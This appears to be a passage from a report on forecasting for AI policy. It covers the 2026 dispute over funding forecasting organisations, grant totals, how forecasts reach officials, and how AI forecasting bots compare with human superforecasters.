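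The survey by Karger and colleagues gives unusually direct evidence on which questions are worth asking. Only about 5% of the variance in the economists' combined forecast of GDP growth for 2030 came from differences between the rapid scenario and the other two, so even a perfect forecast of whether AI progress would be rapid would remove, on average, only that much. The rest would remain because economists are unsure, and disagree, about what very capable AI would do to the economy. A treasury planning its budget would therefore gain little from another forecast of AI capabilities and more from evidence on how quickly firms adopt AI and what happens when they do. Forecasts of AI progress matter more for some other decisions. The economists were more uncertain under rapid progress, giving about a one-in-seven chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be in the labour force by 2050, and a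 government preparing for that outcome would care a great deal about whether rapid progress was coming.

### From a forecast to a four-page memo

Even a well-chosen forecast has to reach officials in a form they can use. In February 2026 the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, opened a competition to turn forecasts into advice. It gave entrants a four-page template, like those officials use to brief political leaders, and forecasts on five subjects, including AI agents, jobs and autonomous weapons. Entrants chose a leader to advise, set out the options and recommended one. People with experience in areas such as national security, energy and AI policy graded the 29 entries. Highlighted entries included advice on India's exposure to a crash in the market for AI chips and on British military doctrine for autonomous weapons.

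The organiser complained that most writing on AI policy reviews technical risks and then avoids the difficult parts of acting on them. An official may have 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. On this view, policy work essentially consists of predicting what the future is likely to be and how an intervention would change it. The Swift Centre also divided the path from noticing a problem to carrying out a decision into eight stages, and argued that AI safety groups concentrate on the first two, finding problems and publicising them. It recommended going straight to written options or even draft legislation.

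The format makes entrants state what they think their policy would change, which a general report can leave out. But entrants received forecasts of the danger from a forecasting group and had to supply much of the reasoning about the policy themselves, so the weaker prediction, the one about the policy's effect, may decide the recommendation. The judges could assess whether a memo was clear and practical, but not whether its advice would work, and a persuasive memo can make a guess about a policy's effect look as reliable as the forecast beside it. A template could reduce that risk by requiring entrants to give the probability at which their recommendation would change.

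### Scenarios and triggers for reassessment

Sarma and colleagues think governments should use AGI forecasts mainly to decide which futures to plan for. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues would like AI planners to do the same for scenarios that are plausible, serious and not yet covered by any plan. This approach suits AGI because informed people's forecasts of when it will arrive differ by decades. Planners still need probabilities, though. They make a rough forecast when they call one scenario plausible and leave out another, and they have to consider likelihood again when they divide a budget among the scenarios they keep.

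They divide policies by how much they depend on when AGI arrives. Staff who can evaluate AI systems would be useful whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050, while strict emergency rules make sense only if powerful AI is close. In the opening example, a safeguard that halved the loss but cost 2 instead of 10 would be worth buying at any probability above 4%. Officials whose forecasters give estimates from 5% to 60% could buy it without waiting for them to agree. Some advocates go further and argue that governments should always prepare for early AGI, because being unprepared would do much more harm than being too cautious. Sarma and colleagues object that this could justify almost any spending, and that badly designed rules can favour large companies and discourage research in ways that are hard to measure.

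One recommendation for policies that depend on timing is to choose in advance the events that should trigger a reassessment. Examples include AI systems completing software projects lasting several weeks on their own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Governments would struggle to check the second because AI companies hold the best data on it.

Bayes' rule shows how strong a trigger has to be. Suppose officials put the chance of the accident at 15%, and a certain test result would appear in 60% of cases where the accident will happen and 30% of cases where it won't. If the result appears, the chance rises to about 26%, which is above the 20% needed to justify buying the safeguard that costs 10. If it doesn't appear, the chance falls to about 9%. Officials could ignore a result that was almost as likely in either case, because the estimate would stay below 20% whether or not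 it appeared. Forecasters can supply these percentages in advance, as they did for a repeat of Active Site's trial.

Different policies need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI systems can demonstrably do, even before anyone sells them, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Help for workers can wait for measured effects on jobs and wages, but governments should prepare the systems that deliver it earlier, since expanding retraining or unemployment insurance takes years. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts.

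They advise against trip wires that set off a fixed response automatically. AI systems have passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests meant to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. Officials can't specify thresholds well in advance, and the right response depends on circumstances they can't foresee. But the same history could also support automatic responses, because if governments keep letting milestones pass, an advance commitment might be the only thing that makes them act. A compromise is to make the review automatic and leave the response open. When the trigger occurs, a named official has to report within 30 days on whether the plan still holds, and only cheap, reversible measures start at once.

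### When a warning changes the outcome

Acting on a forecast can make it false. Suppose a harm has a 40% chance of happening if the government does nothing and a 10% chance if it passes a law, and the government will pass the law only if the published forecast is above 20%. Then no published forecast can be right, because a forecast above 20% leads to the law, which makes the true chance 10%, and a forecast of 20% or lower leaves the true chance at 40%.

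The problem is less severe if the government reacts gradually. If the chance of the law passing were equal to the published forecast, a forecast of about 31% would be correct, since 0.31 × 10% + 0.69 × 40% is about 31%. Forecasters would then have to predict how politicians will respond to the forecast, which is a different skill from judging the danger.

Publishing both conditional forecasts, 40% without the law and 10% with it, removes the contradiction and shows officials how much forecasters expect the law to reduce the risk. But once the law passes, the organisers can score only the 10% forecast, not the 40% forecast that justified the law. If they score the original warning instead, and the harm doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 40% gets a Brier penalty of 0.16 and one who said 10% gets 0.01. If a hundred such warnings each led to a law, harm would follow about ten times instead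 of forty. The forecasters would then look like alarmists, and officials who trusted that record might ignore the next warning.

A reassuring forecast can also depend on the policy response that forecasters expect. According to Karger and colleagues, some economists who expected growth to stay close to its usual rate gave policy responses as one of their reasons. If officials took these forecasts as a reason to do nothing, they would remove part of the basis for them.

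A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about progress in computer chips and became a schedule the industry planned around. Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep to the curve. Predictions of early AGI may similarly attract money and talent that bring it closer, while predictions of slow progress may discourage investment. If AGI then arrives early, the forecasters who predicted it will score well, but nobody will be able to tell how much of their success came from understanding AI and how much from the money their forecasts helped attract.

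Organisers can limit how much policy responses distort forecasters' track records by recording when someone acted on a forecast and excluding the affected questions. They can also judge forecasters on related questions whose answers the response is unlikely to change. For example, a law requiring DNA synthesis companies to screen orders should make an epidemic less likely, but it shouldn't affect how well language models do on a virology test next year.

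## Have AI forecasts changed decisions, and was the money well spent?

It is hard to show that a forecast changed a decision, because hardly anyone records beforehand what officials would do without it. The best available evidence is a public record that a forecast played a part in a decision. A claim of influence that outsiders can't check is weaker. A citation is weaker still, because it shows that an author found the forecast worth mentioning but not that any reader acted on it. Attention, such as a newspaper article or an invitation to brief an agency, shows only that people were willing to listen.

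Much of the public evidence came out during an argument in 2026. Marcus Abramovitch, once the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, started it with *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (Abramovitch, 2026). He addressed the post to effective altruists, who try to find the most useful ways to spend money and time, because donors linked to their movement have funded much of the field. Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied with a list of decisions that the institute's work had influenced.

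### One decision on the record

Rosenberg's best public example is Open Philanthropy's call for better AI benchmarks (the funder is now known as Coefficient Giving). Forecasters in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had predicted that most existing benchmarks would probably saturate within a few years. The tournament also showed that people's disagreements about AI's impact weren't about progress on those benchmarks. Both findings were reasons to fund harder tests that were closer to real work. According to Rosenberg, people told the institute that the tournament had played a role in the call, and the funder's public write-up cites it.

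It isn't clear how large that role was. Rosenberg says only that the tournament "partially inspired" the call, and a funder that follows AI closely could have noticed without it that benchmarks were becoming less useful. Open Philanthropy was also the institute's main backer and uses forecasts in its own work, so its response is weak evidence of how a ministry would behave. Some of the money may have gone back into forecasting. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus Forecasting Tournaments* describes a $532,400 grant to compare language models with human forecasters, made under a call for benchmarks on "consequential real-world tasks". This seems to be the call Rosenberg means.

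The tournament's forecasters badly underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise, but that didn't make the funder's decision a mistake, because harder benchmarks are needed more urgently if existing ones saturate sooner than expected. The same error could have done real damage if the funder had been deciding how soon to prepare for very capable AI.

Research on the prospects of lab-grown meat is a comparable case outside AI. One commenter on Abramovitch's post says this research, some of it by Open Philanthropy, plausibly improved how millions of dollars were used, because donors had good alternatives such as campaigns against caging hens. Another commenter doubts that the research moved people's beliefs in the right direction.

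### Influence that outsiders can't check

Rosenberg's larger claims concern confidential work. He says the institute has informed AI companies' scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a company must have before it develops or releases more capable models. He also says it has advised senior US national security officials and informed research at US and UK government agencies. Some of the security officials' interest came from ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark for AI forecasters, whose results at the time suggested that AI could match the best human forecasters in about a year.

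The Swift Centre also says it has helped AI companies with decisions and is advising a UK minister's team on a central piece of policy.

The claim about scaling policies is plausible. A company deciding how to protect a model against misuse in biology would want to know how much its safeguards reduce the risk, and the institute asked experts almost exactly that in its study of biological risk. The Swift Centre says that most of its income comes from organisations that want forecasts for their decisions. This is some evidence too, because a client who pays shows more interest than an official who attends a free briefing. But a company might buy forecasts to look responsible, or to support a policy it has already chosen.

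Secrecy makes the record look better than it is, because organisations announce that they advised an important client but seldom report that the client ignored the advice. Rosenberg says the institute shows its case studies to its funders, who judge how much the influence was worth. That is better than no check, but the funders have already decided that the institute deserves money. Abramovitch offered to sign a confidentiality agreement and said he might change his mind if he saw the details.

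### Citations and attention

Citations of the institute's work are easy to verify. According to Rosenberg, the *International AI Safety Report*, the AI Index and reports from RAND all cite it prominently. Governments use such documents, so a forecast in one is more likely to reach an official than a forecast on a website. But an author can cite forecasts to argue against relying on them. In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues draw heavily on the institute's panel but use the forecasters' disagreement as a reason to plan for several scenarios rather than one date. The institute has set targets for the number of prominent citations it receives, but that number will be a better measure of how well known it is than of how useful it is.

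The institute has also presented to, or is in contact with, the Congressional Budget Office, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's science and technology department. Newspapers quote its results, but none of this shows that the forecasts changed anyone's decisions.

Rosenberg adds that forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive affect which careers people choose and what the public debates. That is probably true, but his examples include the *AI 2027* scenario and a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that there would be a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2027. Neither came from a tournament, so forecasts about AI can matter a great deal even if tournaments matter little. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, says he changed what he worked on because he finds deep research that introduces new ideas more exciting than collecting numbers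 from many people.

AI Digest's yearly survey is a smaller project. Its organiser says, in a discussion of *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* on the forum LessWrong, that the survey's impact is unclear and that running it again in 2026 was a borderline decision. Setting it up took the organiser 18 hours, and other people perhaps another 20 to 60. A project that takes two weeks of work can be worthwhile without changing a law, and the dispute is mostly about projects that cost millions.

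### The case for ending the funding

Abramovitch argues that people ask how to use forecasting to improve decisions, when they should start with a decision and ask which tool would help. He compares them to enthusiasts for blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, who believe in the technology first and then look for a problem it can solve.

Abramovitch estimates that effective altruist donors have put nearly $100 million into forecasting, and he argues that this is enough for results to be visible by now. Donors sometimes defend speculative grants as "hits-based giving", in which one great success makes up for many failures. Abramovitch replies that this strategy also requires donors to stop funding what fails. For comparison, he points to hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, about 200,000 lives saved by the Against Malaria Foundation, and AI laws that have passed or nearly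 passed. He knows of no comparable case in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision.

He attributes the continued funding to culture. He says forecasting is an enjoyable game that lets people be right when others are wrong, so they can spend an evening moving a market from 57% to 53% and feel they have improved the world's knowledge. If forecasts were really valuable, he argues, most of the money would go to teams of forecasters or to subsidies for markets on important questions, instead of to platforms and software.

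The last argument is weaker than the others. In a reply titled *Forecasting is not overrated and it's probably funded*, a defender of the platforms compares Metaculus to Wikipedia, arguing that building a site where anyone could contribute achieved far more than paying a team of encyclopedia writers would have. The defender adds that tens of thousands of people get information from forecasting sites every day. But a site can have many readers and still have few forecasts on the questions an official needs answered. One commenter on Abramovitch's post had put questions on Metaculus to learn the answers, but usually got too few forecasts to change their own mind.

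More spending could be worthwhile even if past spending was wasted. If the first $100 million had produced only $10 million of benefit, but another $10 million would produce $20 million, the additional money would still be worth spending. Defenders say new money should go towards getting forecasts to officials, and point out that seat belts were useful long before most people wore them. Abramovitch answers that failing start-ups make the same argument about marketing, and that people adopt very useful products quickly, as they did chatbots.

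Abramovitch has less to gain from this conclusion than most people in the field, since his forecasting record would bring him more status if people thought forecasting was useful. But he isn't a neutral judge of where the money should go, because he works at the AI company Mechanize and makes grants for animal welfare, one of the causes he compares forecasting with. A critic of his post replies that most forecasting money comes from budgets for AI and the long-term future, so it wouldn't have gone to hen welfare or malaria nets anyway.

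### Checking the sums

Abramovitch doesn't show how he reached his figure of nearly $100 million. He later wrote that he might add up the grants and investments that weekend. The table below covers seven organisations and is based on grant pages from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a foundation that pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends.

| Recipient | Grants and contracts | Total |
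|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Research, general support, the AI expert panel and two small projects | $17.7 million |
| Metaculus | Platform development and AI tournaments | $11.9 million |
| Mantic | Forecasting by language models | $610,000 |
| Sage | Forecasting software | $550,000 |
| Good Judgment Inc | Forecasts on Covid, bird flu and AI | $456,500 |
| Swift Centre | Workshops for UK policymakers | $200,000 |
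| Hypermind | An AI tournament with Metaculus | $121,124 |

These add up to about $31.5 million, 94% of which went to the first two organisations. The true total is higher because the table leaves out other recipients and some awards, such as a 2021 grant for planning work by Philip Tetlock. The reply that compares Metaculus to Wikipedia gives the funder's total as about $50 million over nearly a decade, and describes this as $10 million a year, though it is closer to $5 million. Abramovitch's figure also covers other donors and includes investments in companies such as Manifold, which investors might get back. So $100 million is possible, but nobody has published the calculation behind it.

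Metaculus received $100,000 in July 2019, $5.5 million in May 2022, $3 million in April 2023, $2.75 million in April 2024, and the $532,400 for comparing people with language models. Only the $100,000 and $532,400 grants, about 5% of the total, were specifically for AI projects; the rest paid for a general platform. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development* says the 2022 grant would give the funder, its grantees and many others better tools for planning in areas such as extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens, so anyone judging that grant would want to know which plans changed.

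The first $100,000 seems to have gone towards the AI tournament whose results Prieto later reviewed. If it covered the whole cost, each of the 111 questions cost about $900. That is cheap if even a few answers affected a large grant.

Abramovitch says the Forecasting Research Institute has received tens of millions of dollars. The table shows a little less, $17.7 million. More than half of that is a three-year grant of $10.08 million, which Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* lists as awarded in February 2025. Tax filings collected in Grantable's *Forecasting Research Institute* show expenses of $1.4 million in 2023 and $2.3 million in 2024. Those filings may not include everything the grants paid for, but they suggest that the work published by the end of 2024 cost a few million dollars.

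Abramovitch's largest mistake was to group the Swift Centre with the Good Judgment Project as having received millions. The centre denied this. Abramovitch said he had taken the totals from the funder's spreadsheets, and promised a correction. Open Philanthropy's *Mantic AI Forecasting Research* lists one award to the centre, for $200,000.

Spending rose shortly before the dispute. A commenter puts the forecasting fund's 2025 grants at $15.9 million, which would include the institute's $10.08 million. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* then offered another $8–10 million for AI tools that help with forecasting and reasoning. On 25 February 2026, however, the funder announced that it was winding the fund down and would probably support fewer of these projects than planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March. Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through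 other funds, including one for AI. Abramovitch welcomed the closure but expects forecasting grants to remain at or above $5 million a year in 2026 and 2027. The main change may be that forecasting projects now have to compete with other ways of making AI safer.

### The institute's reply

Rosenberg shares many of Abramovitch's concerns but thinks he has chosen the wrong comparison. Counting the hens a campaign freed is much easier than measuring the effect of research that many people use a little. Rosenberg would compare the institute with organisations that measure AI progress, such as Epoch AI, or with policy think tanks. The comparison is reasonable on cost, at least. The institute's 2025 grant comes to about $3.4 million a year. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* lists about $5.8 million a year for that think tank, and the wiki's *Epoch AI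 — General Support (2025)* lists about $2.1 million a year for Epoch AI. But similar costs don't show that any of the three is good value, and Rosenberg says that most evaluations of think tanks have disappointed him.

He also argues that since donors and governments are spending many billions of dollars on AI policy, it is sensible to spend a tiny fraction of that on finding out what is likely to happen. His main example is economic policy. Economists greatly influence how governments respond to AI, but some AI researchers think economists are badly wrong about its effects. If both groups write down their forecasts now, governments will later have evidence about whom to trust. That evidence would be useful, but it will arrive only once the forecasts resolve, after some of the money has been spent.

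Abramovitch wants the institute to estimate how much each changed decision was worth and how much more likely the institute made it. If a better safety policy were worth $500 million and the institute's work raised the chance of its adoption by one percentage point, the work would be worth $5 million, which is more than one year's funding from the 2025 grant. If the increase were a tenth of a point, the work would be worth $500,000. Nobody can tell those two effects apart by asking the people involved. Abramovitch also distrusts any argument that multiplies a small percentage by a large sum.

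Rosenberg admits that forecasting has had far less impact than he hoped, and that the institute's experts and superforecasters have often underestimated AI progress. He says documenting that error is useful, but it would be much more useful to identify forecasters whom officials should believe, and the institute is still trying to do that. He also says its forecasts often lack detailed research to explain them, and its conditional forecasts don't always match what decision-makers need. He adds that the institute has recruited too few people who expect AI to transform society soon, so it can't yet run a fair contest between them and people who expect gradual change.

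Rosenberg disclosed at the start that he runs the institute and helped to found it. Abramovitch answered that it is hard to convince people of something when their jobs depend on not believing it, and that Rosenberg should assume he overrates forecasting. Rosenberg's role is a good reason to discount his judgement of how much the confidential work mattered, but not to dismiss facts that anyone can check, such as the citation in the call for benchmarks.

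Another commenter observed that Rosenberg's defence relies almost entirely on examples about AI, and concluded that forecasting should compete for money with everything else in AI safety. Rosenberg said this seemed broadly right, since most of the institute's funding has gone to AI projects or to automating forecasting. He would treat the measurement of AI as a separate field within the AI safety budget, alongside technical research and governance.

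### When influence does harm

A wrong forecast does more damage if officials follow it than if they ignore it, but Rosenberg and Abramovitch both write as if influence were good and only its extent were in question. The $10 million safeguard that would halve a $100 million loss is worth buying if the accident has more than a 20% chance. Officials who put the chance at 25% would buy it, and if the true chance is 30%, they would gain $5 million on average. If a panel persuades them that the chance is only 10%, they won't buy the safeguard and will lose that gain, as well as whatever they paid for the panel.

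One of Rosenberg's critics thinks the superforecasters in the Persuasion Tournament put the risk of extinction from AI far too low, and that advice based on such views could have made AI companies' scaling policies worse. The critic quotes a figure of 1%, but that was the superforecasters' estimate for extinction from any cause. The institute replied that its work in this area has mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists tend to agree.

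That reply answers part of the objection, but two groups can agree and both be wrong. Most participants in the institute's study of biological risk expected AI to match top virologists years later than it did. A company that relied on that forecast to schedule its safeguards would have been too late. The later forecasts of how much AI would help novices in a laboratory were too high, and a company could have used them to justify restrictions that weren't yet needed. Forecasters who err in different directions on related questions can still be useful, but a company would need to know their record before acting on their forecasts.

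Forecasts can also damage the credibility of the people who publicise them. Abramovitch worries that *AI 2027* will make AI safety researchers look like the boy who cried wolf. In the scenario, robots have filled large parts of the ocean with their own economy by early 2030. Abramovitch would bet that they will occupy less than 20% of it by the end of 2032. Lifland also thinks they will probably fall short of 20%, but he gives them about a one-in-three chance of reaching it. He expects many readers to give the scenario some credit if its main developments arrive a few years late. Officials who hear only that the date was wrong may give it less credit.

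### The view from inside the Treasury

James Newport, who runs the Swift Centre, agrees with Abramovitch that funders have spent too much on platforms and research, but he thinks forecasting can help governments. He was a senior policy adviser at the UK Treasury, where he led the team handling its economic and financial response to the war in Ukraine.

In his experience, senior officials often don't know which risks to look at. Forecasters spend weeks arguing over a question's wording without finding out whether any official needs the answer. People who have built AI forecasting tools, some of them inside government, told him their users wanted help finding the most important questions more than they wanted a probability.

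A forecast may also never reach the minister. An official drafts advice, and a senior colleague or the minister's private office has to clear it. Newport says that whoever clears the advice is likely to send back a raw percentage as too technical, and that a minister who did see it probably wouldn't know what to do with it. Some ministers he worked with couldn't read a graph properly. Many questions are also decided by political considerations, and an accurate forecast would have little effect on those.

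Newport thinks the main gain comes earlier, when two people in the same meeting give forecasts 40 percentage points apart. Without numbers, both might have said the event was "likely" and never noticed that they disagreed. Once they notice, they can look for the assumption that divides them. He would count it as a success if people reasoned better, even if their final advice didn't change.

A staff member at Founders Pledge, another charitable funder, reached a similar view while investigating a grant to start a forecasting practice at a security think tank. Almost everyone interviewed saw good forecasts as a by-product of writing useful questions and making disagreements explicit. The staff member, a superforecaster, knows of no important institution that would respond differently to a forecast of 63% than to one of 65%, and sees little point in paying for more precision.

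This account explains why so few forecasts appear in the public record of decisions, but it also makes the benefit harder to test. If forecasting can succeed without changing the advice, outsiders have no obvious way to tell when it has failed. The account also weakens the case for expensive forecasts, because colleagues can expose their disagreements by writing down their own estimates before a meeting.

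Newport complains that practical work inside government has been hard to fund. He says the Bank of England and the body that trains the UK's roughly 50,000 policy officials both wanted workshops, but that he couldn't find funding for the workshops or for the six months that procurement would take. A year later he joined the Swift Centre to work on a funded study of what stops officials using forecasts, which he felt he already knew. He has an interest here, since the centre sells the kind of help he recommends, but the grant figures do support his complaint. Metaculus received about 60 times as much from Open Philanthropy as the $200,000 listed for the Swift Centre's workshops.

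He is less convincing when he says that effective altruist organisations don't use forecasting themselves. Coefficient Giving's staff often predict the results of their grants, and the Effective Altruism Animal Welfare Fund does too. This doesn't show that forecasting helps them choose better grants.

### Governments' own platforms

Newport also says that funders kept backing platforms after the UK government and US intelligence agencies closed their internal forecasting markets. He is right about the American market, which ran from 2010 to 2020, because Metaculus received its largest grant two years after that market closed. The British one is presumably Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting platform that the government opened to its staff in 2020, but Newport doesn't say when or why it closed.

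An agency can close a platform because its sponsor has left or the budget has shrunk, even if the forecasts were accurate. Still, senior officials tend to defend services they rely on, so the closures suggest that few relied on these two platforms, neither of which was mainly about AI.

In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, planned an earlier forecasting project, a market on events in the Middle East. Senators attacked it as betting on terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it almost at once, before it opened. Forecasting could again become associated with objectionable betting. Rosenberg is encouraged that officials now cite prediction markets more often, but one commenter expects the markets' links with sports gambling and insider trading to make governments trust forecasting less.

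The RAND Forecasting Initiative is the closest thing outside government to a public forecasting platform for US officials. It began as Foretell at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, then became INFER and moved to ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory that works for the defence and intelligence agencies, before RAND took it over. Open Philanthropy supported INFER through a grant to ARLIS. All three hosts have close contacts with officials, so the people running the platform had a better chance than most of learning which questions officials cared about. There is evidence that the platform had officials' attention and access to them, but nobody seems to have published a case in which officials acted differently because of its forecasts.

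### What would settle the argument

The simplest improvement would be for officials to write down what they intend to do before and after seeing a forecast. The first record would also state how confident they are and what probability would change their minds. If their choice stays the same, the forecast had no direct effect on it, even if they cite it often. For confidential work, an independent reviewer could read the records and publish only how many decisions changed and how much money they involved. Eva Vivalt, an economist who works on a platform for forecasting the results of social science experiments, has suggested a less formal approach in which organisations would pool their private cases and roughly estimate their value.

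People also change their minds just because they look at a problem again, so a record of this kind needs a comparison group. Vivalt is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions, and says she knows of none so far. A trial in AI policy could take 200 fairly small decisions, such as research grants, and give the decision-makers an outside forecast for a randomly chosen half. For the other half, they would get an equally long briefing without probabilities. If 20 of the 100 decisions with forecasts changed and only 5 of the 100 without, luck would be an unlikely explanation, since the difference is more than three times its standard error.

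That would show that forecasts change decisions, but not that they improve them. If assessors later judged that 13 of the 20 changed decisions had turned out better than the original choices would have, coin tosses would still produce a result at least that good about 13% of the time. Assessors would also struggle to say what a rejected project would have achieved. A funder could avoid this problem by choosing some borderline projects by lottery, but a government can't do the same with a national AI law. For decisions that large, the best evidence available is probably a careful record of what officials intended before and after seeing the forecasts.

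A third group in the trial would help separate Newport's view from Rosenberg's. In this group, three to five colleagues would each write down a probability and discuss the differences, without seeing an outside forecast. Abramovitch has said that asking three smart people is more useful than consulting a crowd. Vivalt replies that this is itself a form of forecasting, and that in her research even five forecasts capture much of the gain from a larger group. In her data, averaging cuts the squared error by about 60%, and adjustments based on research cut the remainder by about another 60%, leaving roughly 16% of the original error. Her forecasters usually know the subject well, unlike some crowds on public sites.

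If the colleagues' decisions improved as much as those of the people who saw an outside forecast, a ministry could get most of the benefit from an hour's meeting, without commissioning a tournament. If the decisions of those who saw the forecast improved clearly more, Rosenberg would have the evidence that his confidential examples can't provide.

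## Can AI systems do the forecasting instead?

A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times. The forecasting company FutureSearch offers AI forecasts that cost a few dollars and take ten minutes. At $10,000 a forecast, a ministry with 100 questions would pay $1 million for answers that would soon become outdated. At $3 a forecast, it could repeat all 100 every week for a year for less than $16,000. A bot will also answer obscure questions that attract too few people on an open platform.

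### How a bot makes a forecast

Metaculus runs its own simple bots to compare language models. Each bot searches a news service for articles about the question, then gives a language model a summary of them, the resolution criteria and a prompt of about 30 lines. The model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each outcome before it gives a probability. The bot repeats this step five times and submits a combined forecast.

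The best bots do much more research. For *Programming Prescience* (2026), Dhawka, Wilson and Head interviewed 15 builders of prize-winning bots. One builder's bot had to forecast a count of cities, so it took a screenshot of the relevant web page, counted 29 dots and gave 29 a 90% probability. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen, describes how Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

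Some builders also recalibrate their bots. Suppose events that a bot put at 90% happened only 80% of the time. A common fix is to convert each probability to log odds, multiply by a constant fitted to past questions, and convert back. A constant of 0.63 turns 90% into 80% and 70% into 63%. This corrects the overconfidence but adds no information about the event, and the constant may be wrong once the builder switches to a newer model.

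Until recently, the choice of language model mattered more than anything builders added. Wilson and Bash, who work for Metaculus, heard from a builder who quit after nine months because a one-line request to the best model worked better. In the second quarter of 2025, one of Metaculus's simple bots came second of 96. In spring 2026, the best of them came only 18th of 173, so extra engineering now seems to help. However, Dhawka and colleagues found that builders often added complexity that didn't help.

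### Bots against Pro Forecasters

Metaculus has compared bots with its Pro Forecasters in five tournaments. In the latest, it gave a team of ten Pros about 100 questions drawn at random from the bots' tournament. The bot team was the ten bots that did best on the remaining questions, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through luck on the questions the Pros also answered. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots and compared the two teams' combined forecasts using a two-sided version of the Peer score. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

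| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

At −20, the bots typically gave about 18% less probability to what happened than the Pros did. At −1.25, they gave about 1% less.

Although the bots' scores fell in early 2025, the bots probably hadn't become worse at forecasting. Metaculus had added multiple-choice and numeric questions, and Wilson and Bash report that the bot team scored −37.5 on the multiple-choice questions, compared with −9.8 on yes-or-no questions. The Pros had also had time to practise as a team. A bot that Metaculus built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and kept entering with only minor changes fell from 4th place to 82nd within a year, which suggests that its competitors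 were improving.

The Pros have scored higher in every tournament, but in 2026 their lead was too small to rule out luck. If the true gap is 1.25 points and scores stay as variable as they were, Metaculus would need about 840 shared questions for the gap to reach twice its standard error. At 99 questions a tournament, that would take more than eight tournaments. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins.

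Although the teams were close, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot when Metaculus ranked everyone individually on the shared questions. The teams may have been close because the Pros could read each other's forecasts and comments. If they had already shared most of what they knew, combining their forecasts would add less. The bots also had a small timing advantage because they forecast in the last 90 minutes of the three days that the Pros had, so a Pro who answered early and didn't return was using older news.

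### The leaderboard and the Metaculus Cup

Metaculus' programme for testing AI forecasters, FutureEval, includes the tournaments and a leaderboard of language models that all use the same simple prompt, with GPT-4o set at zero. In a copy from June 2026, Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* gives the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, a score of 19.5. Two unlabelled scores above it, 36.0 and 22.4, are probably those of the Pros and the Community Prediction.

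In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could pass the community by April 2026 and the Pros by mid-2027. The June copy of the leaderboard doesn't show AI passing the community, but all the models near the top date from 2025. It also leaves out the extra research that the best bots do. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* treats that research as equivalent to nine months of progress in the underlying models, and estimates that the best bots stood at about 31 in July 2026 and were about six months from parity.

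On 5 September 2026, a bot won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other bots came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang had spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on the winning bot. It beat the bots of four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. For a ministry, the low cost may matter more than the win, because it suggests that an agency could build a competitive bot without a large contract.

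Winning the Cup doesn't prove that a bot is more accurate than the best people. The entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the Cup's scoring favours bots, which can cover every question and update at any hour. A bot using OpenAI's o1 came 25th of 617 in early 2025, but Wilson and Bash didn't think this showed that it was as good as a top-5% human on each question. There were also only 42 questions, so luck on one could change the ranking a lot. One question was about which of Metaculus's two bots would rank higher and where. The o1 bot forecast its own performance much better than the community did, and that question alone lifted it from 34th to 25th.

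### Has AI matched the superforecasters?

Live tournaments are slow, so many developers test their bots on questions that have already settled, using only news from before a chosen date. They can reset the bot and repeat the test as often as they like. But the bot may have access to the answers, either because a publisher updated an old article after the event or because the outcome was in the model's training data. In October 2025, Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters. In a test on past questions, a bot with GPT-4.5's accuracy could match the superforecasters' score if it had the answers to a fifth of the questions.

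Those scores come from ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark, which avoids leaks by using questions whose answers aren't yet known. Half of the questions are "dataset" questions, which software generates from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market" questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. At the rate of progress the institute measured in 2025, AI would have matched superforecasters in about November 2026.

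The July 2026 announcement that AI had probably reached parity therefore came about four months early. The top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before. But the Forecasting Research Institute based its claim of parity on not finding a clear difference. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance 41% of the time. That is consistent with parity, but also with a modest lead for either side.

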